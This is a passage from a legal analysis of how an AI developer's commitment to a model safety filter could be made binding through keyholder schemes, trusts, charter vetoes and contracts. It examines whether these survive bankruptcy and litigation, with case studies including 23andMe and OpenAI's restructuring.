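> (1) The Company may not run a model that fails the Filter Test, or weaken the filter, until three of the five Keyholders sign. They may sign only for a reason the trust deed allows, after 60 days' public notice. They are not the Company's agents and take no instructions from it. (2) The Company will pay $20 million to the trustees now, to cover the Keyholders' legal costs and liabilities. No Keyholder is liable for refusing in good faith. This protection does not cover a Keyholder who accepts anything in return for signing. (3) If a Keyholder dies, resigns or loses a key share, the other Keyholders choose a replacement, whom the trustees must approve. They may replace only one Keyholder in any six months, unless fewer than four remain. The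 Company has no say in removal or replacement. (4) A Keyholder who receives a legal demand for a key share or a signature must tell the other Keyholders and the trustees at once, unless the law forbids it, and must ask the court to hear them first. (5) The Court of Chancery will decide disputes. Nobody may sign a disputed release until the court has ruled. (6) Four Keyholders may approve an urgent repair without notice. The approval ends after seven days, and nobody may renew it. The Company may switch the model off at any time.

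The payment comes at the start because a promise of indemnity is worth little if the company itself sues or runs out of money. Levison's experience is a good reason to let keyholders hire lawyers on the first day. The fifth term favours keeping the filter, since the filter stays in place during any delay. The company would probably ask for a deadline in return, so that a weak lawsuit could not block a justified change for years.

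The emergency term needs four signatures because the public gets no chance to object. It covers cases such as a faulty update that makes the filter refuse every request. The company can respond to any immediate danger by switching the model off, so it has little need for wider emergency powers.

Because the keyholders own no stock, the agreement could be challenged under *Moelis*. Putting their role in the charter would largely avoid this problem.

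### Who chooses the keyholders?

The company can defeat the scheme if it can choose new keyholders. In a three-of-five scheme, it needs to replace only three. Replacing one every quarter would give it a majority within nine months, and each appointment might look ordinary.

ICANN's experience shows how quickly a group of keyholders can turn over without any bad intent. All seven officers at the Virginia site started between 2022 and 2025. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lets the operator dismiss an officer who misses every ceremony for a year and retire one after five years, and makes the operator responsible for choosing successors. These rules are sensible for keeping a volunteer group active, but a company that wanted to remove its filter could schedule meetings when its most stubborn keyholders were unable to travel, then use the same rules to dismiss and replace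 them.

Even a company with no say in appointing the keyholders might replace them by technical means. It could create a new signing key, give five shares of it to friendly people, and reprogram its servers to accept the new signatures. To prevent this, the servers should accept a new public key only if the old keyholders have signed it, and the company must be unable to tamper with the part of the hardware that checks this.

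Former keyholders are also a risk because their shares still work after they are replaced. Three who left at different times could recover the key together. After each replacement, the remaining keyholders should issue new shares of the same key, based on a different formula, and destroy the old ones. A former keyholder could secretly keep a copy of an old share, but it can't be combined with the new shares to recover the key. Three old shares from the same set would still reveal the key, so the keyholders should also change the key itself from time to time, and encrypt the weights again if it protects them.

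## What survives insolvency?

In a bankruptcy, keeping the safeguard costs creditors money, although they never promised to preserve it. Suppose the example company owes $8 billion and owns nothing of value except its model, which would sell for $4 billion with the filter or $6 billion without it. Keeping the filter reduces creditors' recovery from 75 cents on the dollar to 50. Whoever runs the company during the bankruptcy has a duty to raise money for creditors, so even managers who believe in the filter will come under pressure to remove it.

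In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee sells the company's assets. In a Chapter 11 case, the existing managers usually remain in charge, with most of a trustee's powers, and either reorganise the company or sell it. Either way, everything the company owns becomes part of a bankruptcy estate, and an automatic stay stops most lawsuits against the company and most attempts to control its property. The safety body would therefore need the bankruptcy judge's permission to continue a suit over the filter, but government agencies enforcing safety or consumer law are largely exempt from the stay.

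Bankruptcy law overrides most terms that take property from a company because it is insolvent, so a clause that hands the weights to the safety body if the company becomes insolvent would probably fail. A restriction is more likely to survive if it applies whether or not the company can pay its debts.

### What rejection leaves of a contract

A bankrupt company can reject a contract, which means it stops performing and leaves the other side with a claim for damages. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019) explains that this power covers executory contracts, in which both sides still have duties to perform. The safety body's contract is executory because the body must keep testing the filter.

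In the leading case on the effect of rejection, the clothing company Tempnology had licensed its trademarks to Mission Product. Tempnology went bankrupt, rejected the licence and argued that Mission could no longer use the marks. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one, in 2019. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a rejection "breaches a contract but does not rescind it", as quoted by Reorg. She compared the licence to a photocopier lease that includes servicing. If the dealer rejects the lease, it can stop servicing the machine, but the customer keeps it until the lease ends.

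The ruling helps someone who has already received a right to use something. The safety body has received only a promise, which is more like the promise to service the photocopier than the right to use it. If the safety body proved a loss of $10 million, it would collect about $7.5 million at 75 cents on the dollar.

Even a very large penalty deters much less in insolvency. An earlier section described an LLC agreement under which removing the filter would cost $3 billion. If a court enforced that penalty and the safety body claimed alongside the other creditors, total claims would rise to $11 billion, and the $6 billion from an unfiltered sale would pay about 55 cents on the dollar. The original creditors would receive $4.36 billion, which is $360 million more than they would get by keeping the filter. They would receive even more in a Chapter 7 case, because penalty claims rank behind ordinary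 debts.

An injunction may be harder to escape through bankruptcy. In *In re Udell* (1994), a federal appeals court held that an employer could still seek to enforce a bankrupt former employee's promise not to compete, because its right to an injunction was not a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. The safety body could make the same argument against a developer that reorganised and kept its model. The argument does not work against a buyer of the model, and it is weaker if the contract also sets damages for breach.

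### Selling the model free of restrictions

Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell property free and clear of other people's interests in it. The seller must satisfy one of five conditions:

- other law would allow such a sale
- the holder of the interest consents
- the interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens
- there is a genuine dispute about the interest
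- a court could make the holder accept money for it.

Many judges treat silence as consent, so the safety body would have to object before the sale hearing.

The last condition decides many disputes over restrictions on use. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), a bankruptcy trustee wanted to sell a plot of land free of a covenant that limited the neighbourhood to houses. The court refused because Indiana law entitled the neighbours to an injunction, and they did not have to accept money instead. A statute that creates safeguard easements should therefore make an injunction the normal remedy. If the safety body had only a security interest in the weights, it would be paid in cash and the model would go to the buyer unfiltered.

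A restriction does not become a servitude just because a contract calls it one. Sabine, a Texas oil and gas producer, had promised two pipeline companies, Nordheim and HPIP, that they would handle all its gas from certain areas. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of Sabine Oil & Gas Corp. on Gas Gathering Agreements*, both companies' contracts stated that they ran with the land and bound successors. Sabine went bankrupt in 2015 and rejected all of these contracts.

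The pipeline companies lost in three courts. Jones Day (2018) reports that the bankruptcy judge called the agreements "fundamentally service contracts relating to personal property of Sabine". In May 2018 the appeals court agreed that the covenants did not run with the land under Texas law, because the deals lacked horizontal privity. Orrick's *New Focus on Horizontal Privity in Oil and Gas Gathering Agreements* (2018) explains that the parties must share some interest in the land besides the promise, for instance because one sold the land to the other and leased it back in the same transaction. Bankruptcy courts applying Utah and Oklahoma law reached the opposite result on similar contracts in 2019.

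Model weights are personal property too, and no statute yet creates a servitude on them. Writing "this restriction binds every later owner" into the contract probably wouldn't protect the safety body, just as similar wording didn't protect Nordheim.

The safety body has a better case if the company transferred a property right to it long before the bankruptcy, because the estate contains only what the company still owns. That right could be the exclusive right to copy and distribute unfiltered versions. But a trustee can undo a transfer made in the two years before the filing if the company received much less than the right was worth and was insolvent or had too little capital. State law often allows four years. Transferring a right worth $2 billion for one dollar would be an obvious transaction to challenge, so the company should make the transfer early, while it is well funded, and keep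 evidence of what it received.

### Keys, escrow and licences

Anyone holding estate property that the company could use or sell must generally hand it over, and a judge can enforce this with a turnover order. The trustee would argue that the key shares are only a way to open a file the estate owns. The keyholders would reply that the company had no right to use the model without the filter, and that bankruptcy does not give it new rights. The trustee could then reject the custody agreement and demand the shares again.

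No court appears to have decided such a case. The keyholders might well lose, but they could hold out for some time. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that simply keeping property after a bankruptcy filing does not violate one main part of the automatic stay. So the keyholders would have grounds to wait for a court order, and those outside the United States might ignore one. A buyer deciding whether to pay the extra $2 billion would have to allow for that delay.

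Money in escrow is more secure than a promise to pay, because the bankruptcy estate usually gets only the company's right to recover the money if the escrow's conditions allow. If the company has deposited $2.1 billion and would forfeit it by removing the filter, creditors would lose more than they gain from removing it.

Section 365(n) offers the best protection for someone who has licensed technology from the bankrupt company. If the company rejects the licence, the licensee can keep its rights to the patents, copyrights or trade secrets, including any exclusive rights, for the rest of the term, as long as it pays any royalties due. It can also demand copies of the technology that the contract entitles it to, such as source code in escrow.

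The company could use section 365(n) by granting the safety body an exclusive licence over unfiltered versions, with a ban on sublicensing. If the licence were rejected in bankruptcy, the body could keep its exclusivity and object if a buyer released an unfiltered version. It could not force the buyer to maintain the filter, because section 365(n) rules out most other orders to perform the contract. The licence might end if the company's assets were sold "free and clear" of other parties' interests. A New Jersey bankruptcy judge held in 2014 that such a sale did not remove licensees' rights without their consent, but in 2003 a federal appeals court had allowed a similar sale to end a tenant's lease after the tenant failed to object.

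### Can a veto keep the company out of bankruptcy?

Federal policy does not let a company waive in advance its right to file for bankruptcy. A lender to Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, tried to prevent a filing with a golden share. When the company broke its loan terms, the lender agreed to hold off in return for one ownership unit, bought for $1, and a rule that every owner must approve a bankruptcy filing. The company filed anyway in 2016. The judge refused to dismiss the case and called the arrangement "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to file, according to Mondaq.

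The result was different in *Franchise Services of North America* (2018) because the stockholder had made a real investment. VanHofwegen's *In Re Franchise Services of North America, Inc* recounts that a subsidiary of the bank Macquarie put $15 million into a car rental company and received preferred stock convertible into 49.76% of the equity. The company's Delaware charter required stockholders' consent to a bankruptcy filing. The company filed without asking for it, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its case. The court saw no reason in federal law to take away a genuine stockholder's vote just because a related company was also a creditor. According to Cullens Group's *Legal Note* (2019), the judges assumed that Delaware law permitted the veto but did not decide whether it did.

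Delaware's bankruptcy court took a harder line in 2020, in another case where Macquarie was the investor. Macquarie had paid $37.15 million for preferred stock in the parent of Pace Industries, a metal parts maker, and obtained a charter veto over bankruptcy. It held 62.5% of that class when the group filed without its consent, according to Butler Snow (2020). Judge Mary Walrath kept the case open and ruled that a blocking right is void even when its holder is not a creditor (Mayer Brown's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Addresses Shareholder Blocking Rights* (2020)). Dechert reports that she also found that Macquarie would owe a duty to all the creditors if it used the veto while the company was nearly insolvent, and that it had made clear it was not considering anyone else's interests.

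Courts distrust a creditor's token share because the creditor uses it to protect a debt at other creditors' expense, whereas an owner who has invested millions has an ordinary reason to care whether the company survives. A safety trust has neither a debt to collect nor an investment to protect, and its deed requires the trustees to ignore everyone's financial interests. The court in *Intervention Energy* did not decide whether its rule covers a non-economic share issued to someone other than a creditor, according to another Mondaq article. After *Pace*, the trust would probably lose in Delaware, although *Pace* is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts.

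The trust would gain little from a veto over bankruptcy filings. Three unpaid creditors could normally force the company into bankruptcy without the board's help, and a company with no cash cannot maintain a filter for long. The example company should leave bankruptcy filings out of its golden share, so that nobody can claim the share is meant to block them.

### A separate company for the model

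Lenders often ask a borrower to put a valuable asset in a separate company with no other business or debts. If the parent fails, its creditors have no direct claim on the asset. The example company could put its weights in a subsidiary that licenses them back to the company for filtered use, and require an independent director's consent before the subsidiary can file for bankruptcy.

A director with a veto over a bankruptcy filing cannot be guaranteed to use it. Weil describes a 2016 case in which an Illinois bankruptcy judge struck down a veto held by a director who owed the company no fiduciary duty. A director who does owe that duty may conclude that filing is best for the company.

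General Growth Properties owned shopping malls through many separate subsidiaries, whose independent managers had to approve any bankruptcy filing. In 2009, shortly after replacing some of those managers, the group put its parent company and well over a hundred subsidiaries into bankruptcy, including some that were paying their debts. Lenders asked Judge Allan Gropper to dismiss several of the cases as bad-faith filings. He refused, holding that the managers owed their duties to the companies and their owner, and could consider the needs of the whole group. He did not merge the subsidiaries' assets, so each mall's lender kept its claim on that mall.

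The filter is vulnerable because the subsidiary's shares belong to the parent's estate, and a trustee can sell them to someone who will replace the subsidiary's directors.

A nonprofit owner would be much safer. Creditors cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, and if it files voluntarily, section 363(d)(1) allows it to transfer property only in accordance with applicable nonbankruptcy law. If the developer went bankrupt, its estate would contain only a licence to run the filtered model, and a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence generally cannot pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent. The main drawbacks are investors' reluctance to fund a developer that does not own its model and the risk that creditors challenge the developer's original transfer of the model to the nonprofit.

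### Promises about customer data

Companies have often promised to protect customers' data and then gone bankrupt. The online toy shop Toysmart, which Disney mostly owned, had promised never to share personal information with third parties. In 2000 it offered its customer list for sale. The Federal Trade Commission sued, then agreed to let Toysmart sell the list to a company in a related business, provided the buyer took the whole website and followed the privacy policy. Dozens of states objected that even this would break the promise. No suitable buyer appeared, and in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

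Congress responded in 2005 by restricting the sale of personal information in bankruptcy. If a company's privacy policy prohibits transferring that information, a sale must now be consistent with the policy or win the court's approval. The court can approve the sale only after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman is appointed to report on the risks. It must also consider the circumstances and find that no one has shown the sale would break other laws.

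RadioShack, an electronics chain, told customers on signs in its shops that it did not sell its mailing list. When it went bankrupt in 2015, it tried to sell records on 117 million customers. The court appointed an ombudsman, and a group of states led by Texas objected to the sale. After mediation, the hedge fund affiliate that bought the brand took only recent email addresses and seven of about 170 kinds of customer data. It had to follow RadioShack's privacy policy and let customers opt out.

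The genetic testing company 23andMe had about 13 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its privacy policy had long warned that a sale of the business might include their data. Anne Wojcicki, the co-founder and former chief executive, set up a nonprofit called TTAM to buy the company, and it won with a bid of $305 million. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri records in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* that more than 30 states initially objected, many because their laws required customers' express consent to a transfer of genetic data. The ombudsman, Neil Richards, also recommended asking each customer to opt in.

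Judge Brian Walsh rejected the company's argument that bankruptcy law overrode the state laws. A for-profit company selling assets under section 363 must generally obey the same transfer restrictions as any other seller. But he approved the sale because 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary's equity to TTAM. Walsh held that the state laws did not treat the subsidiary as an outsider and did not restrict a change in its ownership.

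He also refused to impose the opt-in requirement himself, partly because the parties could have avoided it by transferring ownership through a reorganisation plan, which needed no customer consent and would have cost perhaps $20 million more. TTAM did agree to keep the privacy policy, let customers delete their data permanently, keep data from insurers and limit later sales. Those extra promises would not have applied under the plan.

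California asked three courts to pause the 23andMe sale, and none did (White and Williams, *23andMe Sale Update*; Paul, Weiss). It lost its appeal on 29 September 2026, more than a year after the sale closed. The district judge ruled that the state lacked standing and saw no clear error in the finding that the buyer had acted in good faith (Atkins, 2026, *23andMe Beats Calif.'s Bankruptcy Sale Privacy Challenge*). In October the state accepted $6 million to settle its claims over an earlier data breach and agreed to drop further appeals (Knauth, *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for $6 million*).

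The buyers in these cases had reasons to accept the conditions. Wojcicki wanted to run the same business, and customers who distrusted her could leave, as about 1.9 million did before the sale. A buyer paying $2 billion extra to remove a filter will not agree to keep it.

### Does anything similar protect AI safeguards?

The Bankruptcy Code does not provide for an AI safety ombudsman. The 2005 rule might protect a developer's records of its users' conversations, but it does not cover what a model may do. A judge must still approve any sale of the model outside the ordinary course of business, but will normally defer to the company's business judgment.

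The safety body could ask the judge to make the filter a condition of the sale. In the 23andMe case, Richards proposed a comparable duty on the buyer not to use data against customers' best interests. Walsh declined to impose it because nobody had settled who would interpret it, who could enforce it or which tribunal would hear disputes. The example company's instruments already specify a Filter Test, named enforcers and a court. The judge might therefore find the filter condition more practical than Richards's duty, though creditors would still object to what it would cost them.

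A general law against offering unfiltered models would be stronger than any of these instruments because, on Walsh's reasoning, a buyer in a bankruptcy sale would still have to obey it. Regulators also keep some power after a bankruptcy. In July 2026, Walsh barred California from seeking money from 23andMe's successor over the 2023 data breach but let it pursue other remedies (Insurance Journal, *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach*, 2026). An agency could similarly seek an order over a misleading promise about the filter, unless it hoped to use the unfiltered model itself.

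### The example company's sale

Suppose a buyer offers the estate $6 billion for the weights on condition that it can remove the filter. The company rejects its contracts with the safety body and the keyholders, asks for a free-and-clear sale and demands the key shares. The safety trust objects, invoking its golden share. It can cite *In re Schauer* (1987), where an appeals court stopped a trustee from selling certificates in a farm cooperative without the consent that the cooperative's bylaws required. But those bylaws were set by the certificates' issuer, while this restriction is in the seller's own charter. Bankruptcy courts also usually approve asset sales without the stockholder votes that state law requires.

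If the buyer would rather buy the company itself, a reorganisation plan can cancel the golden share and rewrite the charter. Delaware's corporation statute lets a company carry out such a plan without a further vote of its board or stockholders.

The safety body would also have to act quickly. A sale order normally takes effect after 14 days, and Walsh shortened the wait to ten for 23andMe. Once a good-faith buyer has closed the purchase, an appeal can rarely undo it.

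From strongest to weakest, the instruments would leave roughly this:

| Instrument | What remains after the sale |
|---|---|
| Weights owned by an independent nonprofit | The filter, unless creditors undo the original transfer |
| Exclusive right or licence over unfiltered versions | A possible claim against the buyer, if copyright or trade secret law protects the weights |
| Outside keyholders | Delay, and perhaps a lower price, until a court obtains enough shares |
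| Subsidiary that owns the weights | Little once the trustee sells its shares |
| Contract with the safety body | A claim for a fraction of its loss; perhaps an injunction if the company keeps the model |
| Golden share, even in a purpose trust | A veto in a company that no longer owns the model |
| Public promise | Whatever a regulator can still enforce or the buyer chooses to honour |

A forfeitable escrow deposit would rank above most of the others if it exceeded the $2 billion gain, but a company heading for insolvency is unlikely to have left that much cash untouched.

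## Who can sue, and what would a court order?

Courts act only when somebody sues, even in bankruptcy. The plaintiff needs standing to bring the particular claim. They also have to learn of the breach, be willing to litigate, and reach a judge before customers have copies of the unfiltered model.

| Instrument | Who can sue | Where | What a court can order | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter veto or golden share | The holder | Delaware's Court of Chancery | A ruling that the act is void; an injunction | Days for a temporary order, months for a final one |
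| Contract with a safety body | The body, or a beneficiary the contract names | The court the contract names | An injunction; damages | Much the same |
| Purpose trust | The enforcer | Chancery | Removal of a trustee; a block on consent | Weeks or months |
| PBC's balancing duty | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Usually Chancery | An injunction; rarely damages | Months or years |
| Nonprofit control | The attorney general, occasionally a donor | Delaware, or a state where the nonprofit has assets | An order to follow the charitable purpose; removal of directors | Months or years |
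| Public statement | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state agencies or investors | Mostly federal court | An order about future conduct; damages to investors | Years |
| Published safety framework | The state's attorney general | State court | A civil penalty | Probably a year or more |

These speeds are rough estimates for a plaintiff who already has evidence. Delaware lets stockholders inspect company records, but since 2025 that right has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes. An engineer can lower a filter's threshold without a board meeting, so the right to run the Filter Test is more useful to a plaintiff than a right to see minutes.

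### Suits over a public benefit

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's shares when they file can sue over its balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

A stock market listing therefore makes a suit much easier. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic expected, 2% of its stock would be worth $30 billion, but since its listing, stockholders have needed only $2 million of stock to sue. A safety charity could quickly buy that much. OpenAI is still private, and at the $852 billion valuation given in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, its stockholders would together need about $17 billion of shares.

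A plaintiff who meets the threshold and sues on the company's behalf must still normally ask the board to bring the claim first, or show that asking would be futile. The court will then usually defer to disinterested directors. Damages are also unlikely. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance competing interests properly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the usual charter clause protects that director from paying damages. At most, a plaintiff can realistically hope for an order stopping the release.

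No reported decision appears to have found that a Delaware PBC's directors breached the balancing duty. That may be partly because directors have behaved well, but one would also expect it when only investors can sue, since they usually gain when directors favour profit. A judge asked to weigh the example company's filter against $2 billion would have almost no precedent to follow. An investor could also use the same section to complain that the board had given up too much money for the filter.

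The holder of a golden share sues over its own right of consent, so it doesn't have to own 2% of the stock or ask the board's permission.

### Which court, and whose law?

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, and this rule can decide whether a veto exists. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), VantagePoint wanted to block a merger planned by Examen, a Delaware company that did most of its business in California. VantagePoint held most of Examen's preferred stock. A California statute would have given the preferred stockholders a separate vote, but Delaware law and Examen's charter did not. The Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law applied, so VantagePoint had no veto.

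The internal affairs rule is less decisive for charities. California's attorney general claims the power to supervise out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state, and he relied on that power in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Critics who petitioned him about OpenAI that year argued that the rule did not apply. OpenAI (2025) noted the disagreement in its reply but did not argue the point in detail.

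A charter or bylaw can require stockholders to bring internal disputes only in Delaware, but it cannot shut them out of Delaware's courts. This suits a safety body because Delaware's Court of Chancery is quick and experienced in such disputes. If the company reincorporated in Nevada, its new charter could send internal disputes to a Nevada court, but a contract with its own forum clause would still bind the company. The contract should also name a second Delaware court, because Chancery generally hears contract claims only when the plaintiff needs an order and not just money.

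### Stopping a release in time

A temporary restraining order can keep things as they are for a few days, sometimes before the other side has a chance to respond. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial and requires a fuller hearing. In Delaware, the plaintiff must show that it has a reasonable probability of winning, that it faces harm money cannot repair, and that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. The state's Court of Chancery can also hold the trial sooner. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled the trial for October.

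A safety body that gets 60 days' notice of a release has time for all of this, but it may be too late if it first learns of the release from news reports.

The plaintiff usually has to post a bond to compensate the company if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake. At a discount rate of 10%, a six-month delay in receiving $2 billion would cost the example company about $93 million, and a judge might set the bond near that figure. Few charities could raise that much. The contract should waive the bond, or cap it at a sum the safety body can afford, and state that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware's judges usually give weight to such terms, though they do not have to.

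Unlike a contract, an injunction binds the company's officers and anyone who knowingly helps them after learning of the order, and a judge can punish disobedience with fines or imprisonment. Under section 122(18), the contract cannot make directors pay for a breach, but a director who defies a court order is personally in contempt. A customer who takes delivery of the forbidden model after learning of the order could also be in contempt.

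### Would arbitration or a foreign court help?

Arbitration is a hearing before a decision-maker the parties choose. Several arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two, and most countries will enforce a final award under a 1958 treaty. But an arbitrator cannot jail anyone and has no power over a buyer who never agreed to arbitrate. If the company ignores an emergency order, the safety body has to go to court anyway. The proceedings are also usually private, so the safety body loses the benefit of public pressure on the company. The safety body would do better with a clause that sends technical disputes, such as whether a model has failed the Filter Test, to an arbitrator with a ten-day deadline and leaves injunctions to the court.

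A foreign court might be more useful for this filter, since an American government could be the customer. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests without showing a loss of its own. The Urgenda Foundation used this rule to get a court order requiring the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the country's supreme court upheld the order in 2019. Dutch judges can also attach a penalty to an order, payable to the plaintiff for each day of disobedience. A safety body could therefore get from a judge the kind of payment that American courts won't enforce in a contract.

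The order would be hard to enforce. American states commonly have statutes for enforcing foreign money judgments, but these do not cover injunctions. The example company would therefore worry about a Dutch order only if it had staff, servers or customers in the Netherlands that it didn't want to lose. A developer that wanted to bind itself could set up a Dutch subsidiary and have the subsidiary sign the promise too.

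### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI has had more legal protections for its mission than most companies, and has faced more litigation over it. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

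The profit cap was less firm than it sounded, because the nonprofit both controlled the business and was entitled to any profits above the cap. Its board could therefore agree to give up the cap, and in the 2025 restructuring it exchanged the old arrangement for ordinary shares. Members of the public who had expected to benefit from those profits had no right to object.

The nonprofit's control was tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. No court had to confirm the directors' legal power to dismiss him. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that a later outside review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to prevent a filter's removal.

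Altman's reinstatement shows the limits of litigation. Anyone who thought the directors were wrong to give in had no obvious claim, because the board had the power to dismiss Altman and had itself decided to reinstate him. An attorney general could have asked whether the directors were still serving the charity's purpose, but they would have had a good answer: the charity could do little for its mission if all its staff left for Microsoft.

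### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024. She had standing to sue, as almost nobody else did, because Delaware law treats her as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that OpenAI changed the plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened. The business became a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Neither official had to win a lawsuit, since OpenAI wanted to finish the deal and either of them could have sued to stop it.

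In return for not objecting, they obtained several commitments in October 2025:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can order changes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
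- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receive its papers.
- The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets, or weaken the nonprofit's special Class N shares, "including by way of merger or otherwise".

These terms are in some ways stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, whose members cannot veto a release. The ban on considering stockholders' interests is especially valuable. At the example company, directors who wanted to drop the filter would argue that they owed stockholders the $2 billion. If a court agreed that the filter was a safety question, OpenAI's directors could not lawfully use that argument. The ban also appears to fall outside section 367, which covers only suits over the balancing duty, so a stockholder with a small holding might be able to enforce it, though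 no court has ruled on that.

The commitments are weaker if the committee agrees to remove a safeguard. It can choose to halt a release but has no duty to halt any particular one. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether a model is safe to release. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes a more hopeful expert, who thought the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role" but wanted to know how many people would sit on both boards.

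The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the business, and many of the foundation's directors still sit on the PBC's board too. Kolter does not, and neither does Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who serve on both boards, it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

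California's agreement is easier to enforce than most promises to a regulator. It names the San Francisco Superior Court as its forum. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense, and also gets regular meetings with senior staff.

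Under OpenAI's agreement with the California attorney general, the nonprofit must notify him before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need his approval. The notice requirement covers changes in governance, so the company could remove a filter without telling him. The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, which may complicate a claim against the PBC itself. The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N shares on which its control depends. The two parties can end the agreement by mutual written consent, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from all of it. Californians would have no contractual right to object.

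### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit, the main attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's founding promises, failed in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. Musk, a co-founder who gave $38 million in the early years, first sued in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed another in federal court in August. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. He abandoned his fraud claims just before trial, leaving two claims, according to Fortune (2026). One was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and the other was that it and its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

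Musk's standing to challenge OpenAI's restructuring depended on whether his gifts had created a trust. Donors generally cannot sue a charity over how it behaves, because that job belongs to the attorney general. A donor who gave for a specific purpose, on specific terms, has a better case. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to block the restructuring if a trust existed, and that Musk would have no standing if it did not. In March 2025 she called the question "a toss-up" and refused a preliminary injunction (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She offered him an early trial instead.

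OpenAI (2025) then asked her to reject the trust claim without a trial, arguing among other things that Musk had not made the cash donations himself because they had passed through an intermediary. She refused in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found he had standing despite the intermediary. Musk claimed his gifts came with two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. She thought the evidence for this was unclear enough to need a trial.

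The ruling is encouraging for anyone who funds a safety-minded nonprofit, but it is one trial judge's decision at one stage of a case. A donor who wants to be able to sue should sign a gift agreement that states the conditions and gives the donor an express right to enforce them. Musk, by contrast, had to rely on emails and conversations from years earlier.

The trial began in late April 2026, six months after the restructuring closed. Musk wanted the restructuring undone, more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, and Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, removed from their posts (Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The case went ahead even though the two attorneys general had decided not to object to the restructuring. The judge let witnesses mention the negotiations with them but kept the outcome from the jury (US District Court for the Northern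 District of California (2026), in *Pretrial Order No. 2*). She pointed out that California's agreement disclaims any effect on other cases.

On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, because judges decide claims of this kind, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings. The limit for the trust claim was three years, so Musk could not rely on harm from before August 2021, and the jury found that he had known enough by then. The verdict form told jurors to stop once they had answered the questions about timing (Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*), so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

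Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). He would have difficulty winning, because when he learned of the breach is a question of fact, and the judge found substantial evidence for the jury's finding. He also couldn't appeal immediately in the usual way, because his antitrust claims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the trust claims. By August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had not ruled on that request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she had also appointed a mediator, whose remit includes every claim without a final judgment (MLex, 2026). The dispute may therefore end in a private settlement, with no ruling on what OpenAI's founding purpose required it to do.

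The time limit is a particular danger for safeguards, which tend to weaken gradually. A safety body that overlooks a small breach in the first year to keep good relations may have lost the right to sue by the fifth. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 agree to a period for suing of up to 20 years. The safety body should still object promptly, because a judge is less likely to grant an urgent order to someone who has delayed.

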